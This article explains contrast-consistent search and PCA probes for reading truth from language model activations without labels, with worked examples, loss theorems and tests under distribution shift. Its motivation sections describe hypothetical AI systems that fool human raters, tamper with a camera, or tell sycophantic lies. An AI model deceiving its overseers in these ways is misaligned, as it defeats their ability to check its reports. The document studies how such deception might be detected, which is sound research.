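# Contrast-consistent search and PCA probes: finding truth in language model activations, and what happens when the data change

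## Hidden states, probes and changes of data

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for telling whether a statement is true from the numbers that a language model computes while processing it. It needs no examples labelled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS and a simpler method based on principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique. Across ten datasets, both methods were more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

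People already knew the right answers to the questions in those datasets, but the methods are meant for questions that nobody can check. Using them on such questions means applying a probe to data unlike the data it was fitted on. The topics or wording may differ, or the model may have learned to say what pleases its users. Researchers call any such systematic difference a distribution shift. Much of the work on CCS and PCA since 2022 concerns how distribution shifts affect the two methods.

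### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state or activation. The main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Researchers usually take the hidden state of the last token, because in a model that works from left to right, only that token's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. The choice of layer is less settled. Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false statements about cities in the early to middle layers, but needed much deeper layers for arithmetic.

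A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and a direction as an arrow in that space. Projecting a hidden state onto a direction means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. With only two axes, the hidden state (3, 1) projected onto the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0. This number is the score, and it measures how far the point lies along the arrow. If true statements mostly score high and false ones mostly score low, the direction separates truth from falsehood, at least on those statements.

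A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input and leaves the model itself unchanged. A linear probe consists of a direction *w* and sometimes an offset *b*. In its most common form it turns the score into a probability,

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

with *h* for the hidden state. The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

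Training a supervised probe requires statements labeled *y* = 1 if true and *y* = 0 if false. It starts from an arbitrary *w* and assigns each statement a penalty of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]. If the probe gives a statement a 0.9 probability of being true, the penalty is about 0.1 if the statement is true and 2.3 if it is false. Logistic regression reduces the total penalty through small repeated adjustments to *w* and *b*. A cruder method, difference in means, skips these adjustments and uses the vector from the average false hidden state to the average true one. With either method, the experimenter then tests the probe on statements not used in training. Good results on these statements mean that a weighted sum of the model's activations carries the information, but they don't show whether the model uses it.

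### PCA on a small cloud of points

PCA works without labels. Given a cloud of points, it finds the direction along which they spread out most. The method goes back to a 1901 paper by Karl Pearson, according to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), and four points are enough to show it at work:

(3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1).

The points have a mean of (0, 0), so the first step of PCA, subtracting the mean, changes nothing. Their variance (average squared distance from the mean) is 5 along both the horizontal and vertical axes. It is largest along the diagonal that rises to the right, where it is 9, so this diagonal is the first principal component. The second must be at a right angle to the first, and the variance along it is only 1. In general, PCA puts the variances and covariances in a matrix, here with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and computes its eigenvectors. These are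 the principal components, and the eigenvalues, 9 and 1, are the variances along them.

Suppose the points are hidden states, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) differ in whether the statement is true, and the two outer points differ in something else, such as sentence length. PCA returns the length direction, on which (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both score 0. The salience of a feature is the share of the variance it accounts for, here 90% for length and 10% for truth. Length is a distractor, a feature that an unsupervised probe may pick up in place of truth. Using PCA to find truth relies on the assumption that large variance marks the interesting structure. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, lists this among the method's assumptions and calls it strong and sometimes incorrect.

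### Why look for truth without labels

Labels make it easy to aim a probe, but Burns and colleagues do without them because they are concerned that training can pull a model's output away from the truth and that human supervision may not correct it. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions. If training rewards answers that human raters like, the model may learn to produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Labels for a supervised probe also come from people, so they run out or become unreliable where people cannot judge the answers well. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) still gives the motive that human feedback becomes less dependable as models take on more complex work.

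*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the general problem and illustrated it with a story. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes in the camera feed and a possible plan and forecasts what the camera will show; people then judge whether the forecast looks good. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. The problem is to train a "reporter" that draws on this computation and answers honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there. The natural plan, training the reporter on easy cases in which people know the answer, could produce either of two reporters that would answer those cases perfectly. A "direct translator" puts what the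 predictor has represented into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only where the person is fooled, and in those cases nobody can supply the labels needed to tell the two reporters apart.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that holds in the worst case. Burns and colleagues approached the problem empirically, using the models available. Instead of labels, they used the logical fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

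### Contrast pairs

To apply that fact, they turn each question into a contrast pair, two inputs that are alike except for opposite answers. From "Are cats mammals?" come

- "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- "Are cats mammals? No"

One of the two texts is true and the other false, and nobody has to know which. The answers can also be other opposite labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for a film review. The model processes both texts, and the experimenter records the model's hidden state for each.

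One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so their hidden states differ regardless of what is true about cats. Normalisation is meant to remove this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. CCS then trains a probe to give the two members of each pair confident and opposite probabilities, while the PCA probe uses the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most.

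### How to score a probe

Evaluating the probe requires labels, even when training it does not. Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the threshold, the score above which a statement counts as true. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. A threshold of 1.5 gives an accuracy of 50%, and a threshold of 0.5 gives 75%.

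AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. In the example, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe has separated the two groups almost perfectly but put them in the wrong order. Poulis and colleagues found that supervised probes trained on affirmative statements had AUROCs close to 0 on negated statements in some early layers.

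An unsupervised probe finds a direction without determining which end means "true". In the four-point example, the arrow (1, 1) and its opposite (−1, −1) mark the same line and capture the same variance. The CCS objective has the same sign ambiguity, and experimenters resolve it in different ways. Burns and colleagues scored the test set under both readings and kept the better accuracy, though they also sketched a way to settle the sign without labels. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fixed the sign with labelled examples from the training distribution and kept it when they moved to new data. The choice matters for tests of distribution shift. If a probe's direction flips on the new data, so that it classifies only 7% of the statements correctly, the first method gives a reported accuracy of 93% and hides the flip.

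Choosing the better sign also raises the score of a random probe, one whose weights are random and untrained. Its direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, if there is one, so its scores carry a little information about truth, and choosing the better sign makes that information raise the AUROC rather than lower it. Some random probes reach a high AUROC this way, so they are a fairer floor than 50%. Mallen and colleagues compare their methods against random probes, as does *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). The usual ceiling is a supervised probe on the same activations.

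### Kinds of distribution shift

The tests of CCS, PCA and supervised probes use seven main kinds of change:

- Topic: from comparisons of numbers to translations between Spanish and English.
- Task format: from product reviews with the answers "Positive" and "Negative" to general questions with the answers "Yes" and "No", as in the transfer tests of Burns and colleagues.
- Negation: from "The city of Paris is in France." to "The city of Paris is not in Australia.", both from the datasets of Poulis and colleagues.
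- Surrounding context: from a plain film review to one that comes with the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive", an addition by Farquhar and colleagues.
- Balance of labels: from an even mix of safe and malicious computer commands to a training set in which 99% are safe, as in one test by Canavan and colleagues.
- Difficulty: from "37 + 15 = 52." to "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13.", again from Poulis and colleagues.
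- A speaker who is wrong or lying: from prompts with the name Alice, which the model answers correctly, to prompts with the name Bob, for which Mallen and colleagues had trained it to make systematic errors.

In some of these experiments, the change is in the training data rather than between training and testing. Farquhar and colleagues put Alice's opinion into the training prompts as well, and Canavan and colleagues altered the balance of the training set. This is a serious test for an unsupervised method because it relies only on the structure of its training data, and a distractor there can determine which direction it finds.

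A truth probe can fail on data that look similar to its training set and still do well on data that look very different. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a re-analysis of published probing results, includes supervised truth probes that Marks and Tegmark released in 2023 for models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements reached an accuracy of 0.97 on Spanish–English translations in both models. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger one. A classifier given only the wording scored 0.00 on the same "smaller than" statements, slightly below the smaller model's probe. That score fits the logic of the sentences, since swapping "larger" for "smaller" makes every true statement about two different numbers false.

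### Two explanations for a failure

A probe may fail on new data because the model lacks a suitable truth feature, or because the model has one but the method found something else. Burns and colleagues say that CCS can work only if the model is able to judge whether a statement is true and does so while processing it, in a form that a linear probe could detect. Transfer also requires the model to represent truth along a common direction for different subjects, such as the location of a city and the result of a sum. *Still no lie detector for language models* reports that CCS and a supervised method published by Azaria and Mitchell in 2023 fail to generalise "in very basic ways", and argues that they would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

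If a probe trained on one dataset scores low on another, either explanation could be correct. Training a supervised probe with labels from the new data shows whether truth is linearly readable there. Mallen and colleagues ran this check on the prompts with Bob's name and got an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. So if an unsupervised probe does badly on Bob's prompts, missing information is not the reason. The check doesn't show whether the same direction works in both contexts.

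To look for a direction common to all the datasets, one can train a single supervised probe on them together. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, after their probes for ordinary true and false statements had done little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its own answer for the one the user prefers. The joint probe did well on every dataset. They conclude that poor transfer does not prove the absence of a common direction, which seems right. But the joint probe does not establish that the model has one general notion of truth, because a sum of several narrow directions, each of which varies only within its own dataset, would pass the same test. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the general direction, the model performed slightly worse, whereas pushing them along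 the narrower directions raised its confidence in correct answers.

None of these supervised checks shows which of several competing features an unsupervised method will find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a rival feature of their own and scoring the same probe against both the right answers and the rival. Both features were visible in their plots of the activations, so the failure came from which feature the method found. However, such an experiment uses only one kind of data, so it cannot settle whether two different kinds share a truth direction.

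## How the two methods find a direction

CCS and the PCA probe use the same contrast pairs, and each finds a direction that gives every question a score. CCS starts from a random direction and adjusts it in small steps to reduce a two-part penalty. The PCA probe finds its direction in a single calculation. A small example, with three questions and invented two-dimensional hidden states, shows both methods from start to finish.

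### Building and normalising the pairs

Burns and colleagues keep the hidden state of the last token in each text of a contrast pair, normally from the last layer. For news articles, their prompt lists two topics, and one text ends in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2". The correct topic comes first or second at random, so neither ending is systematically correct.

Write *h*⁺ for the hidden state of the text ending in "Yes" and *h*⁻ for that of the text ending in "No". Suppose a model with only two numbers in each hidden state produces these values:

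| Question | Correct answer | *h*⁺ ("Yes") | *h*⁻ ("No") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | (8, 7) | (2, 2) |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | (8, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | (2, 5) | (8, 1) |

The horizontal coordinate is 8 for every true text and 2 for every false one, so the direction (1, 0) separates them perfectly. The vertical coordinate depends more on the last word, and is at least 3 after "Yes" and at most 2 after "No". A probe with a vertical threshold of 2.5 could therefore give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. These probabilities would be confident and opposite, as CCS requires, but would carry no information about which answers are correct.

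Normalisation closes this loophole. The average "Yes" state is *μ*⁺ = (6, 5) and the average "No" state is *μ*⁻ = (4, 1). Subtracting them,

*x*⁺ = *h*⁺ − *μ*⁺ and *x*⁻ = *h*⁻ − *μ*⁻,

leaves these values:

| Question | *x*⁺ | *x*⁻ | *x*⁺ − *x*⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (2, 2) | (−2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Paris | (2, −2) | (−2, −1) | (4, −1) |
| Sum | (−4, 0) | (4, 0) | (−8, 0) |

The "Yes" states and the "No" states now each have an average score of 0 along any direction, so no linear probe can score one group higher than the other on average.

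Burns and colleagues also rescale the hidden states by their average length, a step they consider less essential. They compute the averages separately for each wording of the prompt and recompute them when they test a probe on a new dataset. Recomputing the averages cancels any distribution shift that moves all the "Yes" states, or all the "No" states, by the same amount. But it requires a batch of unlabelled questions from the new dataset, because a single question has no useful average to subtract.

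### The CCS loss

A linear probe turns each normalised state into a probability of being true:

*p*⁺ = σ(*w*·*x*⁺ + *b*) and *p*⁻ = σ(*w*·*x*⁻ + *b*).

CCS adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce two penalties. The consistency loss for a pair is

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]².

It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. This rules out directions for features that the two texts have in common, such as their topic, because a shared feature pushes both probabilities up or both down. It doesn't rule out a useless probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5. The confidence loss deals with that case:

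[min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The smaller of the two probabilities has to be close to 0 for this penalty to be small, and a pair at 0.5 and 0.5 costs 0.25. Without the consistency loss, however, a probe could escape the confidence loss by giving every text a probability of 0. The CCS loss adds the two penalties and averages over all *n* pairs:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ { [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]² }.

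In the example, with *b* = 0, three choices of *w* give the following results. Each cell in the middle columns shows *p*⁺ and then *p*⁻.

| *w* | Cats | Paris | Sum | Consistency | Confidence | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | 0.88, 0.73 | 0.12, 0.27 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

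The truth direction (1, 0) has by far the lowest loss. The vertical direction has a higher loss than a probe with no direction, because it classifies both cat texts as probably true and both Paris texts as probably false.

Doubling the truth direction to (2, 0) lowers the loss further, from about 0.01 to 0.0002, without changing any answer. A longer *w* pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 regardless of how accurate the answers are. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) tested a probe on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder (the layers that read the input) and a decoder (the layers that produce the answer). On a set of yes-no questions, the probe's outputs looked much more confident on the encoder's hidden states than on the decoder's, but its accuracy was 52% on the encoder and 98% on the decoder. Fry and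 colleagues recommend not treating the outputs as probabilities.

The confidence loss is also asymmetric, since it is 0 when both probabilities are 0 and reaches its maximum when both are 1. Later work often uses a symmetric version that Farquhar and colleagues introduced, which squares the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻.

To minimise the loss, Burns and colleagues start from a random *w* of length 1 and make 1,000 passes over the training pairs with AdamW, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01. They do this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. This choice requires no labels, but it helps only if a lower loss corresponds to a better truth direction.

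The starting point matters more on some datasets than on others. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS from 30 random starts on hidden states from Llama-2-7B. On statements about the locations of cities, all 30 probes reached 99% accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, with a median of 86%.

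### From probabilities to answers

After training, *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ are two estimates of the same quantity, the probability that the answer is "Yes". They need not agree exactly, so CCS averages them:

*p̃* = ½[*p*⁺ + (1 − *p*⁻)].

It then sorts the questions into two groups according to whether *p̃* is above or below 0.5. Fry and colleagues point out that this rule reduces to something simpler. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when *p*⁺ is larger than *p*⁻. Since σ always increases with its input, that happens exactly when

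*w*·(*x*⁺ − *x*⁻) > 0.

The offset *b* drops out, so only the difference within the pair matters. The true and false texts therefore don't have to lie on opposite sides of a boundary. Fry and colleagues plot activations from another model and show that the line where a CCS probe outputs 0.5 does not cleanly separate the true texts from the false ones.

With *w* = (1, 0), the three differences in the example score 4, 4 and −8, which gives the answers "Yes", "Yes" and "No". Because of the sign ambiguity, *w* = (−1, 0) has the same loss but gets every answer wrong. Burns and colleagues keep the better of the two readings, so the accuracies they report cannot fall below 50%.

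Burns and colleagues propose using compound statements to identify the true group without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "22 + 59 = 237" in the other. If the grouping is right, one statement is true and the other false, even if nobody knows which. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. Whichever group the probe assigns the "and" statement to is the false group. This works only if the model evaluates compound statements correctly and the probe, which was trained on simple statements, also classifies compound ones correctly. Burns and colleagues describe the idea but don't use it in their evaluations. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used the logic of conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

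Labels remain the usual way to choose the sign of the direction. Canavan and colleagues, for example, choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC. *CCS-Lib*, a software package by Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025), adds Platt scaling to CCS. This standard technique fits a multiplier and an offset to a classifier's scores, normally with labelled examples. A negative multiplier reverses the direction. The package also replaces the original optimiser with a faster one.

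### The PCA probe

The PCA probe classifies by the same differences, *c* = *x*⁺ − *x*⁻, but chooses the direction along which they vary most:

*w** = the *w* of length 1 that maximises (1/*n*) Σ (*w*·*c*)².

A question belongs to one group if *w*·*c* is positive and to the other if the product is negative. Burns and colleagues call the method contrastive representation clustering with the top principal component, or CRC-TPC.

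In the example, the differences are (4, 1), (4, −1) and (−8, 0). Their variance is (16 + 16 + 64)/3 = 32 along the horizontal axis and (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 along the vertical axis, and their covariance is zero. The first principal component is therefore (1, 0), the truth direction. PCA needs no random starts or learning rate, and it returns the same line every time. It also does part of the normalisation, because its first step is to subtract the mean. The raw differences are (6, 5), (6, 3) and (−6, 4), and subtracting their mean of (2, 4) gives the three differences above.

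At first sight, nothing in this procedure refers to logic. Burns and colleagues justify it by the design of the pairs: if the two texts are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, the largest remaining difference should concern truth. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS, gives a further reason. Let *A* be the score of the "Yes" text along some direction and *B* the score of the "No" text. Then

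Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

Maximising the left-hand side favours directions along which the scores vary a lot and move in opposite ways, so that a high score for "Yes" goes with a low score for "No". Along the horizontal axis of the example, both variances are 8 and the covariance is −8, which gives 8 + 8 − 2(−8) = 32. Along the vertical axis, the covariance is positive, at 1.33, and cancels most of the variance. The PCA probe thus includes a weaker form of negation consistency, because PCA can choose a direction for its high variance alone, even if the two scores are not opposite at all.

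CCS puts more weight on the requirement that the scores be opposite. If a shared feature makes both scores large and positive, σ turns both into probabilities near 1, and the difference between them almost disappears. Fry and colleagues therefore describe CCS as a compromise between a large difference within pairs and a small sum. They built a simpler loss on this idea. For a *w* of length 1, let *D* be the average of [*w*·(*x*⁺ − *x*⁻)]² and *M* the average of [*w*·(*x*⁺ + *x*⁻)]². Their loss is

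(λ − 1)*D* + λ*M*,

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only −*D* is left, and minimising it gives the PCA probe. In the example, the truth direction has *D* = 32 and *M* = 0, while the vertical direction has *D* = 0.67 and *M* = 6, so every value of λ leads to the same choice.

On real hidden states, the choice of objective has a large effect on the direction but not on the accuracy. Fry and colleagues compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over five datasets and four sets of activations, CCS probes from different random starts had a similarity of 0.78 with one another. Probes trained with the new loss, with λ tuned to imitate CCS, had a similarity of 0.63 with CCS. The PCA probe had a similarity of only 0.17 with CCS, although their average accuracies were close, at 73% for PCA and 71% for CCS. Evidently, many directions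 can sort the same questions about equally well, so two probes with similar accuracy on the training distribution may give different answers on other data.

### Bimodal search and Linear Artificial Tomography

Burns and colleagues also tried a third way of choosing a direction, because variance depends on an arbitrary scale. One could multiply the activations along some direction by ten and divide by ten in the next layer, and the model would behave exactly as before, but PCA might now return that direction. Their alternative, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. It minimises

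[Var(*w*·*c* for scores below 0) + Var(*w*·*c* for scores of 0 or more)] / Var(*w*·*c* for all scores).

Stretching the scores multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. In the example, the horizontal scores are 4, 4 and −8. Neither cluster has any spread, so the loss is 0. The vertical scores are 1, −1 and 0, and their loss is 0.375. Unlike PCA, this search has no one-step solution and needs random starts. Burns and colleagues use 20.

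Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Representation Engineering*, applies PCA to differences between random pairs of texts. LAT puts each text into a template question about how much of a concept, such as truthfulness, the text contains. The prompt ends where the answer would begin, so the hidden state at that point should reflect the model's assessment. The direction is the first principal component of the differences *A*ᵢ − *A*ⱼ, where *A*ᵢ and *A*ⱼ are the hidden states for the two texts in a pair. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough, and labels are used only to choose the layer and the direction's sign.

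Random pairs are easier to obtain than contrast pairs, but subtracting one member from the other removes less of what is unrelated to truth. Two unrelated statements differ in subject and wording as well as in truth, and in about half of the random pairs from a balanced set, both statements are true or both are false. Zou and colleagues observe that differences can work better when the members of a pair are alike apart from the concept. They also report that a small fraction of runs do much worse than the average, which happens when the sampled texts differ in some superficial feature and the first principal component captures it.

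On DeBERTa, one of the models from the original CCS experiments, LAT averaged 82% over six datasets, against 69% for CCS. This comparison does not isolate the effect of how each method finds its direction, because Zou and colleagues took the CCS figures from Burns and colleagues and ran LAT with different prompts and the hidden state of a different token.

### What the methods assume

Both methods need the model to evaluate the text while processing it, and the result must be linearly readable from the hidden state at the token and layer the experimenter chooses. Experimenters using LAT try to bring this about with a template that prompts the model for the evaluation, whereas the basic recipe for contrast pairs only appends an answer.

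Both methods also depend on truth being the main difference left within the pairs after normalisation. This can fail on COPA, a dataset in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. For example, if a host serves dinner, the guests might go hungry or be gracious. These answers differ in pleasantness as well as plausibility, and subtracting the averages does not remove the difference in pleasantness because the pleasant answer comes first in some pairs and second in others. Schouten and Bloem developed a variant of CCS that finds contrasting directions by solving an eigenvalue problem. They found that its top direction tracked the sentiment of the answers, while its second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. The PCA probe had the same problem, with 54% accuracy from its first component and 71% from its second.

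Even on much simpler data, the component that carries truth can depend on the choice of token. On statements about cities, the first component was 99% accurate with the hidden state of the answer. With the full stop after the answer, its accuracy fell to 51%, while the second component reached 97%. On comparisons of numbers, using the full stop shifted truth to the fourth component. CCS still scored above 90% on both datasets, so the hidden states contained the information, but PCA ranked it too low.

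Finally, "Yes" and "No" must each be the correct answer to some of the training questions. Suppose the third question in the example were "Is 22 + 59 = 81?", so that "Yes" is correct every time. All the "Yes" texts would have a horizontal coordinate of 8, and all the "No" texts would have 2. Subtracting the averages would turn all these coordinates into 0, removing the difference between true and false texts along with the difference between the two words. The PCA probe would then return the vertical direction.

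The variance due to truth also shrinks as the labels become more uneven. If truth changes the score by ±*d* within a pair and "Yes" is correct for a fraction *q* of the questions, this variance is 4*q*(1 − *q*)*d*². In the original example, *d* = 6 and *q* = 2/3, which gives the 32 found above. An even split gives the full *d*², but if 99% of the questions have the same answer, only about 4% of *d*² remains, and a much weaker distractor can determine the first component.

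Zou and colleagues avoid this cancellation when they compare texts produced under opposite instructions, such as to be honest or dishonest. They reverse every second difference before applying PCA, so that subtracting the mean does not remove the effect of the instruction. They can do this because they know which instruction each text followed. When the answers to contrast pairs are unknown, nobody knows which differences to reverse.

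### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested the methods on six models released between 2019 and 2021 and on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, identifying the topic of articles, completing stories and answering yes-no questions. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 for COPA, and used 60% for training and the rest for testing. They balanced the labels beforehand, so the data met the requirement that both answers occur.

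The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and about nine prompt wordings for each. Zero-shot means asking the model directly without examples, and calibration shifts the threshold so that the model gives each answer half the time. For the supervised ceiling, Burns and colleagues trained logistic regression on both hidden states of each pair. The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

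| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| PCA probe | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Supervised logistic regression | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

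CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by 4 points on average, but T5 alone accounts for more than half of that advantage, and CCS did worse on RoBERTa. The accuracy of CCS varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. The three unsupervised probes scored within about a point of one another, and all of them were at least 12 points below the supervised probe. The unsupervised methods therefore missed much of the information that a linear probe could read from these hidden states.

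A separate test suggests that CCS does more than recover the answers the model would have given. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words and gave it product reviews with the label in the middle of the prompt, so its output at the last token should have contained little information about the label. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy on that token's hidden states, while a classifier based on the model's outputs there reached 71.6%. In T5 and UnifiedQA, the middle layers' hidden states also gave better results than the last layer's, which feed directly into the output. The probes transferred to other datasets in many cases, and CCS on UnifiedQA kept its accuracy when the prompt began with absurd answers to other questions.

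CCS often did well with very few pairs. Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 and progressively more pairs, drawing 32 random samples of each size. More pairs helped, but occasionally a single pair was enough. Results with so little data varied widely between datasets. They conclude from these results and the success of the PCA probe that truth is a salient feature in these models. The test somewhat favoured CCS, because for each model and dataset they trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and finding that prompt requires labels.

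## What the mathematics says the methods will find

Truth takes opposite values on the two texts of a contrast pair, and CCS searches for a feature that does the same. Many other features also do this, and the CCS loss does not favour truth over them. The feature a probe finds depends largely on how strongly each one makes the activations vary. The PCA probe selects for variance directly, while CCS does so through its confidence loss.

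### Any yes-or-no feature can have a perfect loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about the CCS loss. For the first, let *h* be any feature that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, and define a probe by

*p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*.

The consistency loss is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*, and one of these is always 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value. The averaged prediction is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*, so the probe sorts the questions exactly by *h*.

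Suppose *h* records whether a question mentions an animal. For the earlier questions about cats, Paris and 22 + 59 = 237, this probe answers "Yes", "No" and "No". It is wrong about Paris, and its loss is 0. There are eight ways to sort three questions into "Yes" and "No", and every one of them has a probe with zero loss. For *n* questions there are 2ⁿ. (The function σ never quite outputs 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach a loss of 0.)

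Such a probe has to give a high probability to texts that mention an animal and end in "Yes", and to texts that mention no animal and end in "No". Detecting animals is not enough, because a probe that gave both cat texts a probability of 1 would have a consistency loss of 1 for that pair. Up to a change of sign, this combination of animal and ending is an exclusive or (XOR). Truth has the same form in a contrast pair, because a text is true if the correct answer is "Yes" and the text ends in "Yes", or if the correct answer is "No" and the text ends in "No". Normalisation removes the effect of the ending alone but keeps the combination. Among the "Yes" texts, the combination is high for animal questions and low for the rest, and subtracting one average from all of them preserves that gap.

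Whether a linear probe can detect such a combination depends on the model. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that linear probes could read combinations of seemingly unrelated features from LLaMA-2-13B, such as the presence of "true" combined with the presence of "banana". One explanation in the post's discussion is that a model computes a feature slightly differently when another feature is present, and a probe can use that difference. Participants expected these by-products to be much less salient than the features a model needs.

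### Changing the answers without changing the loss

Since real probes never reach a loss of 0, one might hope that truth has the lowest loss among imperfect probes. According to the second theorem, the loss alone cannot guarantee this. Take any probe *p* and any target classifier *g*. Where the probe already gives the target's answer to a question, leave its probabilities alone. Where it does not, replace *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. The new probe gives all the answers of *g* and has the same loss as *p*. The proof checks what a flip does to each quantity:

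- Consistency: *p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1 turns into (1 − *p*⁺) + (1 − *p*⁻) − 1, which is the same number with the opposite sign. Its square does not change.
- Confidence: the symmetric version of the loss squares the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. A flip only swaps these four numbers around.
- Answer: the averaged prediction *p̃* turns into 1 − *p̃*, which lies on the other side of 0.5. The only exception is a *p̃* of exactly 0.5, which a flip cannot move.

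For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has *p̃* = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". After a flip the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, *p̃* is 0.15 and the answer is "No". The consistency loss and the symmetric confidence loss are both 0.01 before and after the flip. The original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so the theorem needs the symmetric version. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for the original asymmetry. If a probe had to give every text the same probability, the total loss would be lowest at 0.4 with the original confidence loss, and equally low at 0.4 and 0.6 with the symmetric one.

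Both theorems are about probes that can assign any probability to any text. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems do not show that a linear probe can do this, or that training would find such a probe.

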